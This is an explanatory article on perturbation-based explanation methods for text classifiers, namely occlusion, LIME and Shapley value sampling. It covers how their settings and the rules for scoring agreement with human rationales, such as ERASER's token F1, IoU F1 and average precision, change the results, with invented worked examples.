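# Settings of Perturbation-Based Explanation Methods and Agreement with Human Rationales

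## Perturbation-based explanations, their settings and human rationales

A text classifier assigns a label and a probability to a passage without explaining why. Perturbation-based explanation methods hide or alter parts of the input, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. The result is usually a list of attribution scores, one per word, that measure each word's influence on the output. These methods work on any classifier because they only need to query it. Their settings are values that the user fixes before the computation starts, such as how many words to hide at once. Researchers often judge the explanations by comparing them with passages that people marked as evidence for the label.

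In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives a 0.90 probability of being positive to a seven-word film review: "Slow start, but superb acting. Four stars." Its rule, which a real user would never see, starts from 0.50, subtracts 0.10 if "slow" is present, adds 0.10 for "superb", and adds 0.40 if "four" and "stars" are both present. The other three words have no effect. Anyone who knows the rule can check an explanation of this classifier by hand, which is rarely possible with a real one.

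### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling

Occlusion slides a mask over the text. Suppose the user sets the mask to cover one word. The method hides "slow", queries the classifier on the remaining text and subtracts the new output from the old one. The output rises from 0.90 to 1.00, so "slow" scores −0.10, which means it counted against the positive label. Hiding "superb" lowers the output to 0.80, for a score of 0.10. Hiding either "four" or "stars" breaks up the pair and lowers the output by 0.40. With a longer span, several positions of the mask can cover the same word, and Captum, a software library of attribution methods, averages the drops over all of them. Its users choose the shape of the mask, the stride (how far the mask moves at each step, one by default) and the baseline that replaces the hidden material (zero by default). Zero can easily stand in for a pixel, but for a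 word the user has to decide how to represent its absence. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, uses separate notation for a text with a word deleted and a text with that word replaced. Deleting "superb" gives "but acting", while replacing it could give "but decent acting", and a real classifier may well return different outputs for the two.

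LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, hides words in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method. They first rewrite the text as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per distinct word, so that 1111111 is the full review and 0001111 is "superb acting. Four stars." LIME draws N such strings at random, where N is the sample count, varying both how many words survive and which ones. It queries the classifier on each matching text; 0001111 comes back with 1.00. Each perturbed copy z then receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

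π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

For text, D can be the cosine distance, which here depends only on how many words are missing. The kernel width σ fixes how fast the weight falls. With σ = 0.25, a copy of the review that has lost one word keeps a weight of about 0.92, while a copy with three words left keeps about 0.15. Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs f(z), choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

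Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the string of ones and zeros for the copy z. The coefficients are the attribution scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the explanation at K words, which they select with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, before the last fit. So the user of LIME has to settle at least N, σ, D and K, along with the way of hiding words. A linear model has no term for "four and stars together", so the fit must divide the 0.40 somehow. Given enough samples and a constant term in the model, each of the two words ends up with something between roughly 0.20 and 0.40, depending on how strongly the weights favour copies close to the full review.

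Shapley value sampling is based on cooperative game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout among players. Here the players are words and the payout is the classifier's output. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* describes a procedure that starts from a baseline, here the review with every word hidden, for which the classifier returns 0.50. The procedure shuffles the words into a random order, restores them one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in output. In the order stars, but, slow, superb, four, start, acting, the output falls from 0.50 to 0.40 when "slow" is restored, returns to 0.50 with "superb", and rises to 0.90 with "four". The word "four" is credited with the whole 0.40 increase and "stars" with nothing, because "stars" came before "four". Repeating the procedure with new shuffles evens this out. Averaged over every possible order, "four" and "stars"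 score 0.20 each, "superb" 0.10 and "slow" −0.10. These scores add up to 0.40, the difference between the baseline output and the output for the full review.

Even seven words have 5,040 possible orders, so the method samples them. Captum draws 25 by default. In 25 draws, "four" might be added after "stars" 14 times and score 0.22 while "stars" scores 0.18, although the classifier treats the two words identically. The user chooses the number of orders, the baseline, and whether words are added singly or in groups. The documentation of SHAP, another library, traces its sampling algorithm to Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko (2010) and recommends its version for users who have a large background set instead of a single reference value. Researchers have not agreed on what the baseline should be, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods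 for language models, still lists the choice as unclear.

### One review, many explanations

The scores therefore depend on more than the review and the classifier. One can write an explanation e as

e = E(x, f, θ)

where E is the method, x the input, f the model and θ the full set of settings. For LIME and Shapley value sampling, θ includes the random seed, since a second run with fresh draws can give other scores. Nothing in x or f determines θ. The user brings it.

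The table shows results for the invented review with x and f held fixed. Both occlusion columns use a stride of one and average over overlapping mask positions.

| Word | Occlusion, span of one word | Occlusion, span of two words | Shapley values, all orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| start | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| but | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| superb | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
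| acting | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| stars | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With a span of two words, "acting" scores 0.25, higher than "superb", even though the classifier doesn't use the word. This happens because one of the two masks that cover "acting" also covers its neighbour "four", and averaging over the masks gives "acting" half of that drop. Each column is correct for its method and settings, but a reader who saw only the middle one would probably conclude that the classifier relies on "acting".

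With five span sizes and three ways of hiding a word (deleting it, replacing it with a neutral marker, or replacing it with another word), occlusion alone can produce up to fifteen explanations of one prediction at a single stride. Varying the stride can produce more.

Naming a method leaves much of θ unspecified, so a paper that reports only "LIME" does not identify which explanation it computed. Among software libraries, the default sample count for LIME is 5,000 in DIANNA's *lime_text*, 100 in Interpreto and 25 in OpenXAI's *Lime*. The text sampler in the ELI5 library deletes words by default, but its documentation suggests a non-empty replacement to preserve text length. The generic version of Captum's *Lime* takes the distance weighting, the perturbation method and the simple model as arguments.

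### Human rationales and the ERASER benchmark

With so many candidates, people want a standard for judging them, and an obvious one is what a human reader would point to. A human rationale is the part of an input that an annotator marked as evidence for its label. In the invented review, an annotator might mark "superb acting".

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced the idea to train classifiers on fewer labelled examples, not to check explanations. An annotator who labels a review has already read it and found some reasons for the label, so marking those reasons should take little extra effort. They used 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative. For positive reviews, annotators were instructed to mark "the most important words and phrases that would tell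 someone to see the movie". One of the three researchers marked rationales in 1,800 reviews, typically between eight and nine per review. In a smaller timing study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to label with rationales as to label alone.

Zaidan and colleagues then used the rationales to build extra training examples. They cut a marked passage out of a review and trained the classifier to be less confident about the shortened version than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

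This origin matters when the marks are later used as an answer key. The guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and allowed them to skim a plot summary even at the risk of missing a rationale. The four annotators differed in thoroughness, from about 5 rationales per review to about 11. A follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), treats the choice of passages as partly random. The marks also leave out a lot that a classifier can use. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the marked passages alone, it did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages removed. An unmarked word that an explanation highlights may therefore be one the classifier uses.

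Rationales became a common test for explanations with ERASER, a benchmark whose name stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. Earlier work had used different datasets and different metrics, which made it hard to compare methods or to track progress. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought seven datasets with human rationales into one format. Besides the film reviews there are articles on clinical trials (Evidence Inference), yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ), claims to check against sources (FEVER), reading comprehension across several sentences (MultiRC), commonsense multiple-choice questions (CoS-E), and sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from or contradict the other (e-SNLI). The texts differ enormously in length, from an average of 16 tokens in e-SNLI to more than 4,700 in Evidence Inference. A film review averages 774.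 (A token is the unit into which software splits a text, a word or a piece of one.)

DeYoung and colleagues knew that many of the original rationales were incomplete, so they hired annotators to mark some of the film reviews exhaustively. The original rationales cover about 7% of the text in the validation reviews, while the exhaustive ones cover about 19% of the text in a set of 50 reviews. Changing the instructions can evidently more than double how much text annotators mark.

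### Agreement and faithfulness

Agreement, which many papers call plausibility, is the measured overlap between an explanation and a human rationale. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model relied on. In the invented review, the two differ because the classifier relies mostly on the printed star rating, while the annotator marked the reviewer's argument, "superb acting". An explanation that highlights "four stars" is therefore faithful but has no overlap with the rationale, while one that highlights "superb acting" matches the rationale perfectly but misdescribes the classifier. A better measure of overlap would not resolve this mismatch, because the annotator was explaining the review and knew nothing about the classifier.

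Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Nobody asked to mark evidence of atheism would choose that word, so the explanation would agree poorly with human rationales. It was valuable because it showed that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the data.

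An explanation can also agree closely with human rationales when the classifier's answer is wrong. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts with labels and human rationales. In one example, annotators labelled a post as hate speech, but a classifier built on the language model BERT labelled it as merely offensive, even though LIME's explanation of the classifier included several of the words that the annotators had marked.

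Whole methods can rank differently on agreement with human rationales and on deletion tests. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how much each token contributes to its summary of the text. Attention agreed better with the human rationales, but deleting the words that LIME scored highest lowered the classifier's output by 0.187 on average over several deletion sizes, against 0.129 for attention.

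That deletion test is one of two faithfulness scores in ERASER. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the label it predicted on the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing words the model relied on should lower its confidence in the prediction. A negative score means that the model became more confident without those words. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because a small drop in confidence means that the selected words are nearly enough to support the prediction on their own. DeYoung and colleagues credit the idea for comprehensiveness to the shortened reviews of Zaidan and colleagues, but they remove the words selected by the explanation.

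Both scores need a definite set of words, whereas occlusion, LIME and Shapley value sampling return a number for every word. One of ERASER's solutions is to keep the top-scored words up to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, so human marks affect even a score meant to measure only faithfulness. The annotator of the invented review marked two words, so r is the two highest-scoring words. With single-word occlusion, these are "four" and "stars". Without them the review reads "Slow start, but superb acting", and the classifier returns 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. On "Four stars" alone it returns 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. The annotator's own choice, "superb acting", would have scored 0.10 on comprehensiveness and 0.30 on sufficiency, both of which are worse.

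## How agreement with human rationales is scored

Papers on text classification mostly report three agreement scores, all of which appear in ERASER: token F1, intersection-over-union (IoU) F1 and average precision. These scores can easily rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

### Token F1, IoU F1 and average precision

Suppose an annotator labels this invented 20-word sentence positive and marks "warm and funny" and "worth the money":

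"Despite a slow opening, this small British film with two fine leads is warm and funny, easily worth the money."

The rationale covers 6 of the 20 words. The table ranks the nine highest-scoring words in two explanations of a classifier's output, with the annotator's words in bold. Each explanation's scores sum to one over the whole sentence.

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- |
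| 1 | **warm** 0.24 | fine 0.14 |
| 2 | **funny** 0.22 | British 0.13 |
| 3 | **and** 0.18 | **warm** 0.12 |
| 4 | is 0.12 | **funny** 0.11 |
| 5 | British 0.08 | **worth** 0.10 |
| 6 | film 0.06 | **money** 0.09 |
| 7 | **worth** 0.04 | **the** 0.06 |
| 8 | **the** 0.03 | **and** 0.05 |
| 9 | **money** 0.02 | leads 0.04 |

Token F1 needs a definite selection of words, so take the top six from each explanation. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the explanation selected. Token F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

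token F1 = 2 · (words in both) / (words selected + words marked)

Explanation A has three words in common with the rationale and scores 6/12 = 0.50. Explanation B has four and scores 8/12 = 0.67.

IoU F1 compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. The IoU of two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that either one covers. A selected span counts as a match if its IoU with some human span exceeds 0.5. Precision is the share of selected spans that match, recall is the share of human spans that have a match, and IoU F1 is again the harmonic mean of the two. DeYoung and colleagues allowed partial matches because one extra word prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

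The six words from explanation A form two spans, "is warm and funny" and "British film". The first shares three words with "warm and funny", and together they cover four, so the IoU is 0.75. The second matches nothing. Precision and recall are both one half, so IoU F1 is 0.50. The six words from explanation B are all isolated. Each has an IoU of at most 1/3 with a three-word phrase, so explanation B's IoU F1 is zero. People mark whole phrases, including an "and" or a "the" that may matter little to the classifier. This favours methods whose scores vary smoothly along the text, such as occlusion with a long mask.

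Average precision uses the whole ranking and needs no selection. Go down the list, note the precision so far at each marked word, and average those values over all the marked words. In explanation A the marked words sit at ranks 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/7 + 5/8 + 6/9) / 6 = 0.81

In explanation B they are at ranks 3 to 8, which gives an average precision of 0.59. Average precision is one way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve, so many papers call it AUPRC. Others report mAP, its mean over many texts.

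So explanation B scores higher on token F1, and explanation A scores higher on the other two measures. The ranking can also depend on the measure with real classifiers. Mathew and colleagues used both attention and LIME to explain one BERT classifier that they had trained on human rationales as well as labels. Attention scored slightly higher on IoU F1 (0.120 vs. 0.112), but LIME scored higher on token F1 (0.452 vs. 0.411) and average precision (0.722 vs. 0.626). The gap on IoU F1 is probably too small to mean much, but a paper that reported only that measure would have ranked attention first.

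### Binarisation

Taking the top six words was an arbitrary choice. Any rule that turns continuous attribution scores into a set of selected words is called binarisation, and three kinds are common. A top-K rule keeps a fixed number of words, a threshold keeps every word that scores above a fixed value, and a learned length comes from a model that predicts how much of each text to select. Here is what the first two do to the invented explanations:

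| Rule | Token F1, A | Token F1, B | IoU F1, A | IoU F1, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Top 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top 8 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Score above 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Score above 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Increasing the number of words from three to six reverses the ranking by token F1, and so does lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the attribution scores stay the same. Binarisation is therefore a setting like span size or sample count, although the user applies it after the method has run.

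Like ERASER, Mathew and colleagues took K from the annotations. They kept five tokens in their deletion tests because annotators had marked about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average post. A single K makes sense when texts are about equally long, but it would poorly suit a mixture of posts and full-length reviews.

Thresholds have a similar problem with length. If the scores add up to one, the average score is about 0.043 in a 23-token post and about 0.0013 in a 774-token film review. A threshold of 0.05 can select at most 19 words, however long the text is, and a threshold of 0.5 can select at most one.

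In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) estimated the best percentage of words to select as the rationale with a kernel regression model, which predicts a value for a new case from similar known cases. They used the same procedure for every explanation method they tested, so no method had a more favourable rule, although the regression model still has settings of its own.

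Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, tried many values of both K and the threshold. They selected the top 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20 or 25 words, stopping at 10 for LIME, and used six thresholds between 0.001 and 0.5. One of their datasets was HateXplain. The other was BullySent, about 6,400 social media posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Their main results give these token F1 scores:

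| Method | HateXplain, top-K | HateXplain, threshold | BullySent, top-K | BullySent, threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Integrated gradients and gradient × input score words using the classifier's internal derivatives, without hiding any text. Attention clearly leads on HateXplain, and LIME clearly leads on BullySent, where attention does worse than integrated gradients. Qureshi and colleagues also report plain IoU, the overlap between selected and marked words without the 0.5 cut-off. On BullySent, LIME had the highest plain IoU under top-K, at 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the next-best method. Under thresholding, LIME scored 0.11, just behind two methods at 0.12.

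These results are tentative, partly because Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each explanation method, with a penalty for explanations that departed from the human rationales. Each row therefore describes a different classifier. The penalty weight that worked best was 5 on HateXplain and only 0.05 on BullySent, and the hundredfold stronger penalty might explain some of attention's success on HateXplain's English posts. In an appendix, they also state that attention had the highest IoU on both datasets, which contradicts their main results.

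The two agreement scores are also hard to reconcile. For a single text, token F1 equals 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU). With an average IoU of 0.11, LIME's average token F1 over the same posts cannot exceed 0.20, yet it is given as 0.34. The paper may have averaged the two scores in different ways. The safest conclusion is that the method with the best score on one dataset under one scoring rule may well not have the best score elsewhere.

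### The score for selecting every word

An F1 score means little without knowing what an empty-headed strategy would get. Suppose the rationale covers a share p of the words and an "explanation" simply selects all of them. It includes every marked word, so recall is 1. The share of selected words that are marked is p, so precision is p. Therefore

token F1 = 2 · p · 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

For the invented sentence, p is 0.30, and highlighting the whole sentence gives a baseline score of 0.46. Explanation A, with its top six words, scored 0.50, which is barely better.

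If a human rationale covers a share p of the words, selecting a share q at random gives an expected precision of p and an expected recall of q, so F1 is roughly 2pq / (p + q). This rises with q, so an uninformative explanation scores best when it selects every word. A binarisation rule chosen to maximise F1 will therefore push weak explanations towards selecting more words.

For the film reviews, the baseline depends heavily on how much text the annotators marked. Brinner and Zarrieß found that the original rationales cover 7.2% of the words, while the more exhaustive ones that DeYoung and colleagues commissioned for the test reviews cover 31.4%. Selecting every word gives a token F1 of 0.13 against the original rationales and 0.48 against the exhaustive ones. A score of 0.40 would therefore be about three times the first baseline but below the second.

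The best method in the comparison by Brinner and Zarrieß reached an F1 of 0.473 on the denser annotations, about the same as highlighting the entire review. Highlighting everything gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the annotated share of the review, or 0.48 at the average density. The exact baseline could be slightly lower, because the formula flattens as p grows, so averaging F1 over sparse and dense reviews gives a lower figure than applying the formula to their average density.

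Density estimates also differ between papers. The 31.4% is well above the 19% that DeYoung and colleagues reported for exhaustive marks. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives 11.3% for the original rationales. These papers cover different sets of reviews and may split the text into words differently, so anyone who wants the baseline should compute p on the test texts used.

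Density can also vary between labels within a dataset. Carton and colleagues report that the rationales in e-SNLI cover close to 40% of the words when one sentence follows from the other, but only 16% when the two sentences are neutral towards each other. The select-everything baseline is 0.57 for the first group and 0.28 for the second. An explanation method could look much better on one label solely because of the annotation instructions.

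Selecting every token generally doesn't inflate IoU F1, because it produces one long span whose IoU with a short phrase is far below 0.5. In the invented sentence, the IoU is 3/20.

Average precision has a different baseline. If the attribution scores are random, precision stays near p throughout the ranking, so average precision is also close to p. DeYoung and colleagues scored random rankings on all seven ERASER datasets. The table lists their results alongside LIME's and the share of words marked in the validation texts. For the film reviews, that share comes from the exhaustive annotations.

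| Dataset | Share marked | Average precision, random | Average precision, LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence Inference | 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 7.1% | 0.074 | 0.073 |
| MultiRC | 18.5% | 0.186 | 0.208 |
| Film reviews | 19.1% | 0.259 | 0.280 |
| FEVER | 21.6% | 0.244 | 0.291 |
| e-SNLI | 25.6% | 0.357 | 0.513 |
| CoS-E | 27.1% | 0.594 | 0.544 |

LIME beat random scores by almost the same margin on film reviews (0.021) and MultiRC (0.022), although its raw agreement with human rationales was much higher on film reviews (0.280, compared with 0.208). It did no better than chance on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the two datasets with the longest texts.

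CoS-E breaks the pattern, with random scores far above the share marked and LIME below them. The excess on e-SNLI probably has a simpler cause, the shortness of the texts. For a text of n words with r of them marked, the expected average precision of a random ranking is

(1/n) · [ Hₙ + (r − 1)(n − Hₙ) / (n − 1) ]

where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 20 words and 6 marked this gives 0.40, not 0.30, because a lucky hit near the top of a short list counts for a lot. With 774 words and 31.4% marked it gives 0.32.

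### Annotators who disagree

The scoring described so far uses a single fixed rationale for each text. In practice, several people often annotate the same text and mark different words, so someone has to merge their annotations.

Suppose three people annotate the invented sentence. The first marks "warm and funny" and "worth the money", as before. The second marks only "warm" and "funny", and the third marks "fine leads" and "warm and funny". A majority vote keeps three words, "warm and funny". A union keeps every word that anybody marked, eight in total. With the top six words from each explanation, token F1 is:

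| Target | Explanation A | Explanation B | Every word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority (3 words) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Union (8 words) | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The choice of merging rule can reverse the order, as explanation A scores below the baseline under the union. Qureshi and colleagues used the union to evaluate their explanations. Mathew and colleagues had two or three sets of marks for each hateful or offensive post. They averaged these sets to train their classifiers, so a word everyone chose carries more weight than a word only one person chose.

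Sometimes the annotation instructions fix the density of the rationales. For a reading comprehension dataset, *PALRACE* (2021), 179 Chinese students marked words relevant to answering a question about a passage, with a limit of five words per passage. The final rationale consists of the five words that students chose most often. An annotator who considered a whole sentence relevant could not mark all of it if it was longer than five words.

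DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators' marks with the majority vote. On 96 film reviews with two annotators each, the average token F1 was 0.80. Recall was 0.99 and precision 0.69, so individuals had marked nearly everything in the merged version plus a good deal that the merging removed. On BoolQ, with three annotators per document, the F1 was 0.62. These scores are somewhat inflated because each annotator's marks helped to form the majority vote. Even so, 1.0 is not a realistic reference point for an explanation when individual annotators score 0.62 on BoolQ.

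Annotators find it even harder to agree on rationales for hate speech. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between annotators' marks in two datasets. The IoU was 0.35 on HateXplain and 0.67 on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians' Instagram pages. An IoU of 0.35 corresponds to a token F1 of about 0.52 between two annotators of the same post.

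Changing how human rationales are merged can raise one agreement score and lower another. Muscato and colleagues trained BERT-type classifiers on rationales merged in different ways and compared the models' attention weights with the human annotations. With one training method, switching from majority to union rationales on HateXplain raised IoU F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered average precision from 0.745 to 0.239. Token F1 rose only slightly, from 0.504 to 0.534.

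They also calculated how closely the agreement scores move together across their classifiers:

| Pair of scores | Correlation, HateXplain | Correlation, HateBRXplain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IoU F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Token F1 and average precision | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| IoU F1 and average precision | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The first row suggests that token F1 and IoU F1 are often correlated, at least for attention. The bottom row shows that a classifier's IoU F1 on HateXplain does not help predict its average precision. However, there were only about ten configurations per dataset. With ten points, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so the middle values are very uncertain. Attention is also not a perturbation-based method, and LIME or occlusion could behave differently.

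Another problem is that Muscato and colleagues define "IoU F1" in two ways. Their main text describes a score with a threshold such as 50%, but the formula in their appendix, 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU), is algebraically equal to token F1. They report different values for IoU F1 and token F1, so their code presumably did not use the appendix formula. Readers should check the code before comparing IoU F1 between papers.

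People still disagree when they judge a finished explanation. In a small follow-up, Muscato and colleagues had five people rate explanations of 40 HateXplain posts on a scale from 1 to 5. For one post, they rated the plausibility of the highlighted words 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

### Human rationales under deletion tests

If a human rationale is to be the answer key, one can ask how it would score as an explanation. Carton and colleagues ran the deletion tests on human rationales themselves, using six datasets and four types of classifier, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They defined comprehensiveness much as ERASER does, but turned sufficiency around:

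sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r alone))

Here a high value is good, and 1 means that the marked words support the prediction as well as the full text does.

With RoBERTa, sufficiency was 0.85 on MultiRC and 0.77 on e-SNLI, so the classifier's confidence fell by 0.23 on average when it was given only the marked words of e-SNLI. Comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets, so RoBERTa kept much of its confidence when the human rationales were removed. The scores also depended heavily on the classifier. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four classifiers.

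A human rationale can score low because it is incomplete or because the classifier is at fault. In one FEVER example, the claim was that 1997 was the year of the album "No Way Out", and sufficiency was 0.005 because the annotator's rationale left out the album's title. In a comment from WikiAttack, a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, the annotator missed a second insult, which was enough for the classifier, so comprehensiveness was 0.001. In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", where the two sentences conflict, but the classifier had not learned that contrast, and sufficiency was 0.002.

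A classifier's default answer can also distort the scores. The WikiAttack classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment counts as perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each score against the result for an empty input. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments scored as barely more informative than an empty text.

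A model can become less confident without making more errors. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident but more accurate when given only the marked sentences. Its accuracy fell on e-SNLI and on short film-review snippets from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Carton and colleagues then removed random words from the human rationales and measured how quickly the two scores fell. For the full-length film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, which means that the remaining marked words still supported the prediction. Comprehensiveness fell fast, which means that the words returned to the rest of the text could support it too. Together, these results suggest redundancy, with many marked passages that each support the same prediction. MultiRC showed the opposite pattern, as expected when an answer depends on several sentences together.

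Redundancy in human rationales affects how recall should be interpreted. If an annotator marks nine passages praising a film and an explanation selects three of them, its passage-level recall is one third, even though the classifier may have needed only those three.

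## Masked span size, stride and replacement in occlusion

Hiding more words at once in occlusion spreads each word's score over the neighbouring words, which usually makes the explanation look more like the phrases that people mark. This spreading comes from the arithmetic and would happen with any classifier. Hiding more words also shows how the particular classifier reacts when several pieces of evidence disappear together, so a rise in agreement with human rationales could come from the spreading or from the classifier's reaction.

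### How overlapping masks spread a score

Let w be the masked span size in words. For each word, Captum averages the drops over all mask positions that cover it.

Suppose that the stride is one and that word effects are additive, so hiding several words lowers the output by the sum of their separate effects. A word in the middle of the text then lies under w different mask positions. If an influential word stands d places away, w − d of those positions cover both words. The first word therefore receives this share of the influential word's effect:

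(w − d) / w

With several influential words, the shares add up. If a_j is the effect of word j, the score of word i is

score(i) = Σ a_j · (w − |i − j|) / w

where the sum runs over all words fewer than w places from i. For a span of five and a single influential word with an effect of 1, this gives:

| Distance from the influential word | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
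| Mask positions that cover both words | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

One word has become a bump of nine words, eight of which have no effect on the output.

A wider masked span can raise agreement with human rationales. Take the invented sentence "The plot is thin at times, but this really is superb work from everyone on the screen, young and old." Only "superb" affects the classifier's output, and an annotator marks the seven words "this really is superb work from everyone". With single-word masks, a rule that keeps every word scoring above 0.5 selects only "superb". Its IoU with the human span is 1/7, or 0.14, so the span counts as missed. With five-word masks, the same rule selects "really is superb work from". The IoU rises to 5/7, or 0.71, so the span counts as found, and token F1 rises from 0.25 to 0.83.

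The classifier, the text and the selection rule have not changed. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't change either, because "superb" accounts for the whole effect in both selections. Using the longer mask amounts to assuming that evidence comes in phrases. This is often true of annotators' rationales, but the assumption has no basis in the classifier.

The guess can also be wrong. If "superb" were the first of the seven marked words, the top five words would include two unmarked ones, and the IoU would be 3/9. If an annotator marked only "superb", the IoU would be 1 for the single-word explanation and 1/5 for the smoothed one. Smoothing can also obscure conflicting evidence. If "superb" has an effect of 1 and "dull" an effect of −1 in "superb, if dull", a span of five shrinks their scores to 0.4 and −0.4 and gives the three words before "superb" the same score as "superb".

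Brinner and Zarrieß deliberately smoothed their occlusion scores by using five-token masks, because the smoother result scored higher on IoU F1. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) builds smoothing into a classifier that selects its own rationales. Each word's value influences a neighbour at distance d with strength exp(−d²/σ), and the training objective pushes σ up to favour longer spans, with the stated aim of matching human annotations. With σ = 10, the strengths at distances one to four are 0.90, 0.67, 0.41 and 0.20, close to those of a five-word mask in occlusion. The smoothing is an explicit part of this model's design, whereas a reader of an occlusion heatmap may not know that any smoothing took place.

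### Text edges and stride

The formula holds only away from the ends of a text. Captum's source code never starts a mask before the first word, so only one mask position covers that word. Suppose a review opens with "This film really is superb" and only "superb" matters. With a span of five and a stride of one, every mask that covers any of the first four words also covers "superb", so all five words get the full score.

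Stride mostly affects the amount of computation. For a film review of 774 tokens and a span of five, a stride of one requires 770 masked copies, while a stride of five requires 155, the last of which masks only four tokens. But with a stride of five the masks no longer overlap, so all the words in a block get the same score, and the result depends on where the blocks fall. In the sentence about the thin plot, the block that contains "superb" is "superb work from everyone on". Its IoU with the human span is 4/8, which doesn't exceed 0.5, so the span counts as missed. If the sentence began with "Yes", every block boundary would shift by a word. The block would then be "is superb work from everyone", with an IoU of 5/7, and the span would count as found.

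Intermediate strides can cover words unevenly. With a span of five and a stride of two, some words lie under three mask positions and their neighbours under two. An influential word under three positions ties with both neighbours at the full score. The documentation of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, an image tool, warns that coverage is uneven whenever the stride doesn't divide the window size, and that a stride longer than the window leaves gaps that no mask covers. Captum rejects strides longer than the window.

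Default strides also differ between libraries. Captum moves the mask by one position, while the occlusion tool documented by deel-ai uses a patch size of three and a stride of three. A user who sets a span of three in both and keeps the default strides gets scores that rise and fall gradually from Captum, and a block of scores with abrupt edges from the deel-ai tool.

### Redundant and interacting words

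There is a good case for longer masks that doesn't rest on agreement with people. Single-word masking can miss evidence entirely, because the rest of the text may make up for the hidden word. Suppose an invented classifier returns 0.90 for a review that contains "superb" or "brilliant" or both, and 0.50 if it contains neither. A second classifier has learned that "not" reverses "good". The table gives their outputs:

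| Phrase | Nothing hidden | First word hidden | Second word hidden | Both hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| superb, brilliant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
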